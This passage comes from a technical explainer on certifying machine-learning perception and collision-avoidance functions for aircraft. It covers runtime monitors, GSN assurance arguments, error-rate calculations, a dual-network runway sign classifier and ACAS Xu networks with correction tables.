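If a second network is available, the aircraft can switch to it instead of stopping. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, a NASA study by He and Schumann, compared two taxiing networks in simulation. One was accurate overall but slightly biased when the aircraft was on one side of the centreline. The other did better there but made large errors far out on the opposite side. The study's monitor uses such findings to switch to whichever network suits the situation, and uses the conventional fallback only if neither does. The switching rules also have to prevent abrupt steering changes and repeated switching between networks.

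Trials with real aircraft have covered only parts of such a system. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how Collins demonstrated run-time assurance for collision avoidance with two Boeing test aircraft. A neural network and a conventional planner each proposed a route around the other aircraft. The neural network used positions broadcast by radio, not camera images. A monitor predicted where each route would lead and chose between them, including in tests with a deliberately defective network. Boeing's account of the 2025 taxiing trials with the Cessna Caravan mentions no automatic monitor.

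### Certifying the monitor

If a monitor is as complicated as the network, the manufacturer has two components that are hard to certify instead of one. Cofer asked in 2020 whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

For taxiing, a monitor can often be simpler than the network it checks. The network has to steer accurately from images, whereas the monitor only has to detect when the aircraft is getting too close to the runway's edge. A GPS-based monitor can do this with a few lines of arithmetic, which engineers can specify, trace and test like any other software. A manufacturer can then develop the monitor, the switch and the fallback to a higher assurance level than the network. ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft with functions too complex to verify fully, is based on this idea. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include FAA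 and Boeing staff, explain the reasoning behind its second revision.

EASA bans lowering assurance levels inside a constituent, so a monitor with a higher level than the network would presumably have to be a separate part of the system. The higher level also requires considerable work. According to *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), the aircraft maker Volocopter had to follow strict aeronautical standards for its monitor and integrate it separately into log analysis, test rigs and test flights, but its engineers could use the same specification throughout.

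The reply is less convincing for monitors that depend on data. An autoencoder is a neural network, so it needs learning assurance too. Dario and colleagues' box monitor and Stanford's 34 atoms use simple calculations, but a program derived the boxes and weights from training images. An inspector can verify that the code applies them correctly, but still needs evidence that they separate right answers from wrong ones. Dario and colleagues describe only rule-based monitors, such as most ODD monitors, as verifiable and certifiable.

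Some functions also lack a simple alternative to the network. When a network replaces a lookup table, the original table can serve as a backup, but no table lists every view of a taxiway. For the Airbus taxiing classifier, a conventional monitor could use lidar to detect that something is in the way and overrule the label Negative. But it would have no simple way to check whether an object labelled Vehicle is actually a person.

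## Writing the assurance argument

The assurance argument explains why a manufacturer's test reports, proofs and data descriptions together show that an aircraft is safe, which an inspector might not be able to tell from reading them alone. It links a safety claim to sub-claims, and each sub-claim to evidence. Manufacturers of conventional software can rely on DO-178C for most of this reasoning, even though the standard doesn't spell much of it out. The equivalent standard for machine learning is still a draft, so a manufacturer with a perception classifier has to write the reasoning down.

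### Goal Structuring Notation

Safety engineers often draw such an argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main elements. The examples here are for a warning function based on the taxiing classifier:

| Element | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
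| Goal | A claim | The network misses at most one obstacle image in ten |
| Strategy | The reasoning that connects a claim to its sub-claims | Argue separately about new scenes and about small changes to known scenes |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | The test report |
| Context | Information that limits or explains a claim | The ODD |
| Assumption | A statement that the writer deliberately leaves unsupported | The pilots keep looking out of the window |
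| Justification | A reason for choosing a claim or strategy | Losing the warning is only a minor failure condition |

Arrows run from each claim down to whatever supports it. They must not form a loop, so no claim can support itself, even indirectly. A context or assumption applies to everything below the claim it is attached to. A small hollow diamond under a claim means the writer has not developed the claim yet.

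When writers draw arrows linking a claim to two supporting sub-claims, they assert that the claim must be true whenever both sub-claims are. SCSC warns that drawing an argument in GSN "does not establish the truth" of it, and recommends that reviewers actively look for objections. The 2021 version of GSN added symbols for recording these objections in the diagram.

### An argument for the taxiing classifier

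Suppose a manufacturer wanted to use a network like the Airbus prototype to warn pilots of obstacles while taxiing. (*Safe Integration of Machine Learning in Aircraft Platforms* uses a similar function as its theoretical example.) The pilots still look out for themselves, so a missing warning is a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The main claim would be that, within the ODD, the function fails to warn of an obstacle less than once per 1,000 flight hours. It could rest on seven sub-claims:

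| Sub-claim | Evidence | What somebody still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The limit on missed images is strict enough to meet the limit per flight hour | Safety assessment and a calculation | How often obstacles appear, and how similar successive images are |
| 2. The test images represent the ODD | Coverage tables, recorded taxi routes | Whether the list of conditions is complete |
| 3. The network labels no more than the permitted share of obstacles "Negative" | Test report | How many of the images are independent |
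| 4. Noise, brightness and contrast do not change an obstacle's label to "Negative" | Robustness certificates, camera measurements | Whether the perturbation set matches what happens to real images |
| 5. The installed network gives the same labels as the tested one | Comparison tests, a bound on rounding errors | Little, if the bound is valid for the flight computer |
| 6. The system recognises when the aircraft has left the ODD | Monitor tests | Whether the network and the monitor fail in the same conditions |
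| 7. Another component finds each object and cuts it out of the picture | None yet | Everything |

Sub-claim 7 would carry the hollow diamond, because the Airbus prototype only receives images that somebody has already cut out.

The biggest judgement is whether the seven sub-claims together are enough. For example, none of them covers a raindrop on the lens within the ODD unless the test images happen to include one. An authority could accept every item of evidence and still reject the argument because of a gap like this.

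Writing out the claims also shows that some of the existing evidence counts errors the claims don't cover. The prototype mislabelled 197 of 1,342 images, but that total includes errors such as a truck labelled as an aircraft, while sub-claim 3 concerns only obstacles labelled "Negative". The evidence for sub-claim 4 has the same problem, because Elboher and colleagues counted any wrong label as a failure. A manufacturer would have to repeat the proofs with "Negative" as the only forbidden label for pictures of obstacles, and more images would probably pass.

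### From flight hours to images

Sub-claim 1 needs a calculation that turns a limit per flight hour into a limit per image. Pai provides one for the braking system that detects No Entry signs. It again starts from 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree, which breaks a failure down into possible causes, allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed detections. With an average of two signs per flight, the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

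The software looks at twelve images and confirms a sign if the network has found it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more. If the network misses each image with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of this is

$$\Pr(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}.$$

For $p = 0.1$ the result is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, and it reaches the limit at $p \approx 0.124$. Pai therefore requires the network to miss at most 10% of test images. To be 99.9% sure that the true miss rate is within 1.2 percentage points of the measured rate, the developer needs 26,393 independent images, about 20 times as many as in the taxiing test set.

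So a network that misses one image in ten would be good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000, but only if the misses are independent from image to image. Suppose snow half covers one sign in 100, and the network misses those signs in all twelve images. The system then misses at least 1% of signs, 50 times the limit, although the error rate per image has risen by only about one percentage point.

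Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but argues that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements, which developers must verify with realistic, correlated images. This works if developers also test the limit for whole signs, since a network can meet the limit per image and still fail the limit per sign. Showing with 95% confidence that the network misses signs at a rate below 2 × 10⁻⁴ takes about 15,000 independent encounters with a sign and no misses.

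The choice of formula also affects how many images the network may miss. Dmitriev, Rhein and Beller assessed the same braking system in 2024. According to Pai, they used a different formula, which allowed the network to miss 19% of images if five detections were enough to confirm a sign. Under Pai's formula, a system with that miss rate and the same five-detection rule would miss about 4 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, twice the limit.

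Pai also suggests dividing the permitted error rate between a lack of robustness and other failures on new images. Sub-claims 3 and 4 would then share one limit on errors, but Pai leaves the details to future work.

### The runway sign classifier

The fullest published example of such a case comes from the Technical University of Munich and a contractor at NASA. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that finds and reads airport signs in images from a camera on the aircraft. The DAL it needs depends on how it is used. DAL D is enough if the system only shows pilots what it has read. It needs DAL C if it sounds a warning or brakes when the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission, and it would need DAL B or A for autonomous taxiing. The team had already made a case for DAL D, and in this paper they make one for DAL C.

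The argument keeps DO-178C but reinterprets its documents. The image datasets count as high-level requirements, and the trained networks count as low-level requirements and software design. Testing a network on the images then counts as checking that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones. Luettig and colleagues instead assign the data to the low-level requirements, so an applicant would need to agree on the interpretation with the authority first.

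Dmitriev and colleagues go through 23 objectives that DAL C adds to those for DAL D:

| How they address the objective | Number |
|---|---|
| Peer review of requirements, networks, test procedures or results | 7 |
| Tests of the networks | 5 |
| Checking that the test images cover the data requirements | 1 |
| Treating the trained networks as the software design | 1 |
| Tests or reviews of the network model, in place of the program on the aircraft's computer | 4 |
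| Appeal to the system's architecture | 5 |

The last row matters most because it includes four objectives that a neural network can't meet in the usual way: tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones, identifying derived requirements, measuring how much of the requirements the tests cover, and measuring how much of the code they cover. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that the system doesn't need to meet these directly, because it has two different networks and a monitor that compares their answers. The fifth objective in the row concerns how parts of the program exchange data and control each other. According to the detailed compliance table, ordinary methods could meet it but the team left this work out, so the argument from architecture applies only to the other four.

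#### The documents

The team produced written requirements for the system and its data, two version-controlled datasets, review records, test results and the compliance table, which also lists the corresponding EASA objectives. A purpose-built tool links each data requirement to the image files that meet it.

One of the resulting tables covers 552 images but lists the weather for only 480: 228 in fair weather, 108 in rain, 96 in fog and 48 in snow. The other 72 seem to have no weather label. A reviewer can find such a gap in a minute with a table like this, but might never find it by looking through the images.

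#### Two networks and a monitor

The first network, YOLOv2, was trained on images from the flight simulator FlightGear. The second, Faster R-CNN, was trained on X-Plane images and scored an average precision of 100% on its test set. The monitor forwards the first network's output only if both networks identify the same sign and their boxes overlap with an IoU of at least 0.32. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid.

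Dmitriev and colleagues set the IoU threshold at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. The average IoU between the two networks' boxes was 0.66. The threshold is lenient, since two boxes of equal size still pass when one is shifted sideways by half its width. A sign's class probably matters more than its exact box, but the threshold was chosen for availability, which doesn't measure how many wrong answers the monitor stops.

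#### What the argument leaves out

All the images are simulated and come from three airports. The requirements call for different electronic hardware for each network, but the team didn't install the networks on aircraft hardware. It left the analysis of robustness and stability to future work, so the case has no equivalent of sub-claim 4 for the taxiing classifier.

The data requirements also cover only short distances, with signs between 10 and 16 metres away, whereas Pai's braking system has to detect signs from up to 85 metres. With Pai's figures of three seconds for the pilot to react and braking at 6 metres per second squared, an aircraft that detects a sign at 16 metres can stop before it only if it is taxiing at about 9 knots or less. Pai's example assumes speeds of up to 30 knots. The short range may be fine for a system that displays signs to the pilots, but a warning at DAL C would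 need data from much farther away.

### Do the two networks fail independently?

In aviation, engineers may develop two components at a lower assurance level than the function they perform together, if the components are independent enough that one fault won't make both fail. Dmitriev and colleagues use this rule to build a DAL C system from two DAL D networks.

To keep the networks different, the requirements call for separate data, network designs and programming languages, and for different people to build and verify each network. This protects against a bug in one training program, a quirk in one simulator or a mistake by one engineer.

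Other causes can still affect both networks. They receive images from the same camera, so dirt on its lens can cause errors in both. Both datasets follow the same list of airports, weather and distances, so both lack whatever the list omits. Neither network was trained on a photograph of a real, faded sign.

The monitor is most useful when the networks read a sign differently, because it then blocks the answer. If both miss the sign, there is no disagreement for the monitor to detect. Yet a missed sign is the most dangerous error for a system meant to keep aircraft from entering a runway without permission.

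As with a network and its monitor, multiplying the two networks' error rates can be misleading. In an invented example, each network misses 2% of signs. If the misses are independent, both networks miss the same sign 0.04% of the time. But if a quarter of each network's misses are signs so hard to see that both networks miss them, the joint rate is about 0.52%, or 13 times as high. Testing each network separately would show a 2% miss rate in both cases.

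Dmitriev and colleagues do not report how often both networks fail together. They measured how much the two networks' boxes overlap, and regard the shape of the overlap distribution as consistent with the networks being dissimilar. But overlap can be measured only for signs that both networks found. To test for common failures, a developer has to run both networks on the same images and count the signs that both miss. A test on 552 independent images with no joint miss would give a 95% upper bound of about 0.5% on the joint miss rate, which is far too high to show that the system meets the limit for a major failure condition.

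A second source of information would probably be more independent than a second network. For example, an airport map and a GPS position could show that a holding position is near even if snow has covered its sign.

EASA's ban on lowering assurance levels inside a constituent may be another obstacle. A European applicant would presumably have to present the two networks as separate constituents and convince EASA that they are independent.

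### An argument with a complete specification

Engineers can make a much stronger case when they know the right answer for every input. For example, the designers of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems, calculated in advance how good each possible piece of advice, such as "climb" or "turn left", would be in each situation, and stored the scores in a table. The table is too large for current aircraft computers. Even a heavily reduced one for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB.

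Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less space. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, from the German Aerospace Center, combine such networks with a list of corrections:

1. They train networks on every situation in the table.
2. They run the networks on all those situations and compare the advice with the table's.
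3. They store the correct advice for each situation in which a network was wrong.
4. In flight, the program looks in the list of corrections first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

The result agrees with the table in every listed situation, however poor the networks are. A worse network only makes the list longer. Christensen and colleagues tested this on simplified, open-source systems for horizontal and vertical avoidance:

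| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations in the table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Networks give the right advice | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections needed (approximate) | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare the totals with the 4 GiB for ACAS X, but the simplified systems have far fewer situations and store only the best advice for each one, without the scores. A plain list with one byte per situation would hold the same advice in 2.05 MiB for the horizontal system and 34.8 MiB for the vertical one. This is smaller than the networks with their corrections, and the list would need no learning assurance. A more compact format could reduce the vertical system to an estimated 20 MiB, but the plain list could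 also shrink to about 17 MiB by using half a byte per situation. The study therefore demonstrates a way to argue for correctness more than a useful saving of memory. Networks might save space on the full systems, which would have roughly 1.2 billion situations in each part of the horizontal table and 130 million in each part of the vertical one.

The argument for correctness is unusually simple because the developers checked every input. EASA's objective LM-04 concerns how much worse a network might do on inputs it hasn't seen, and here there are none. For the same reason, Christensen and colleagues train and test on the same data, which would be a serious mistake with a perception classifier.

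However, the guarantee holds only at the points in the table, and real aircraft are usually between them. The program rounds each situation to the nearest point, while the original systems interpolate between points. In the horizontal system, neighbouring angles are 9° apart and the largest distances are 8,000 feet apart. Even perfect agreement with the table therefore doesn't show that rounding a situation leads to the right advice. The claim that the table itself gives good advice needs separate evidence.

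In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, De Grancey and colleagues designed an earlier version that covered the gaps between the points. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, a verifier divided the space of situations into 304,000 boxes and checked whether all the advice a network could give within a box agreed with the table. Boxes where the check failed or was inconclusive went into the corrections. This guarantee is better, but it covers only fixed speeds and aircraft already at their closest point. The networks were also much larger, at 122 to 218 MB.

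*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) presents an assurance case for this hybrid, built from reusable argument patterns that follow the draft standard from SAE and EUROCAE. According to Christensen and colleagues, the case uses GSN to connect proofs and performance measurements to the draft's objectives. Its central step is to treat the table as the specification, so checking agreement with the whole table verifies every requirement. Gabreau and colleagues caution that the case reflects their reading of the draft and may have to change when the final standard appears.

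#### Why this doesn't work for camera images

A perception classifier has no such table. There are about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 grey levels, and nobody has a list of the correct labels for all of them.

Storing the 197 test images that the Airbus prototype got wrong, with their correct labels, would also be nearly useless, because the camera will almost certainly never record exactly the same 1,024 grey levels again. If the program instead accepted any image close to a stored one, a neighbourhood small enough to guarantee the label would hardly ever contain a new image, and a larger one might include pictures of something else.

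The ACAS approach can still help with the parts of a landing or taxiing system that have an exact specification, such as calculating a position from runway corners and comparing the trained network with the installed one.

### Other ways to organise the case

The FAA and NASA supported the development of a more general template, the Overarching Properties. Luettig and colleagues give its three parts:

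- Intent: the behaviour that the developers have defined is correct and complete compared with the behaviour that people want.
- Correctness: the implementation behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

The applicant decides how to argue for each property and breaks the argument down until evidence directly supports every premise. For the taxiing classifier, intent is difficult to argue because nobody can fully define what a vehicle looks like. Innocuity is also difficult because nobody can identify the weights that the task doesn't require. Proofs and tests mostly support correctness, so an applicant could submit many of them and still leave intent and innocuity largely unsupported.

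Luettig and colleagues tried both this template and EASA's process on a network that identifies LEDs by their electrical behaviour. They met key EASA objectives, but many others didn't apply because those objectives concern how people work with AI. The Overarching Properties helped them find several "defeaters", or reasons why an argument might be wrong. The two approaches seem to complement each other, since EASA's list makes it harder to forget an activity and the broader template requires the applicant to explain what the activities achieve.

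In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply the Overarching Properties to an AI-assisted system that aligns an aircraft with the runway. They use safety assessments at several levels to find failures specific to machine learning, then write arguments to address them.

A working group in Toulouse wrote IRT Saint Exupéry's white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* to identify the obstacles to certification and guide research. The group asked whether developers can overcome these obstacles by choosing suitable learning techniques or whether engineering and certification practices have to change. An applicant can use the paper to check for questions they have missed, but would still have to construct the assurance argument.

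In October 2026, Ignacio Vidal Franco, of Boeing in Spain, and Neophytides published the newest guidelines, *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development*, which cover air taxis and similar aircraft as well as satellites. They recommend involving authorities early, introducing functions in small steps, monitoring them in flight, and documenting models and data thoroughly. This is sensible advice for running a project, and most of it would also produce evidence for an assurance argument.

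### What holds manufacturers back

Vidal Franco and Neophytides argue that a system needs more than good technical performance to enter service. Developers also need to explain and trace its behaviour, quantify its uncertainty, test it in conditions that differ from the training data, and provide human oversight and a predictable fallback. Manufacturers can work on several of these themselves, for example by improving their data or adding a conventional backup, but others depend on an authority deciding how much evidence is enough.

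Bezzecchi and colleagues put more weight on the cost of satisfying EASA and the FAA separately. Luettig and colleagues point out that the functions easiest to certify, those with little effect on safety, may not be valuable enough to pay for the extra work. *Safe Integration of Machine Learning in Aircraft Platforms* predicts that approval will be a "formidable task" for any applicant with a new and untested product, partly because the public and the media will be watching.

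### Approvals so far

It is unclear whether any authority had approved a learned perception function on a crewed aircraft by December 2026. Applicants had expected EASA's first approvals by the end of 2025, but Bezzecchi and colleagues did not report any.

Ryan's September 2026 article on EASA's AI conference mentions no approved perception function. It describes three of the conference's ten finalists, which were chosen from 50 AI systems. One helps pilots weigh options, another analyses safety reports, and the third helps engineers with certification paperwork. The maker of the cockpit system stresses that the pilot still makes the decisions.

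Under EASA's current limits, a first approval could be for DAL C at most. A system that advises pilots who are also looking out of the window would be the easiest to justify. The closest documented precedent is the Collins altitude network, for which the FAA agreed a method of compliance at DAL D, but that network doesn't use a camera.
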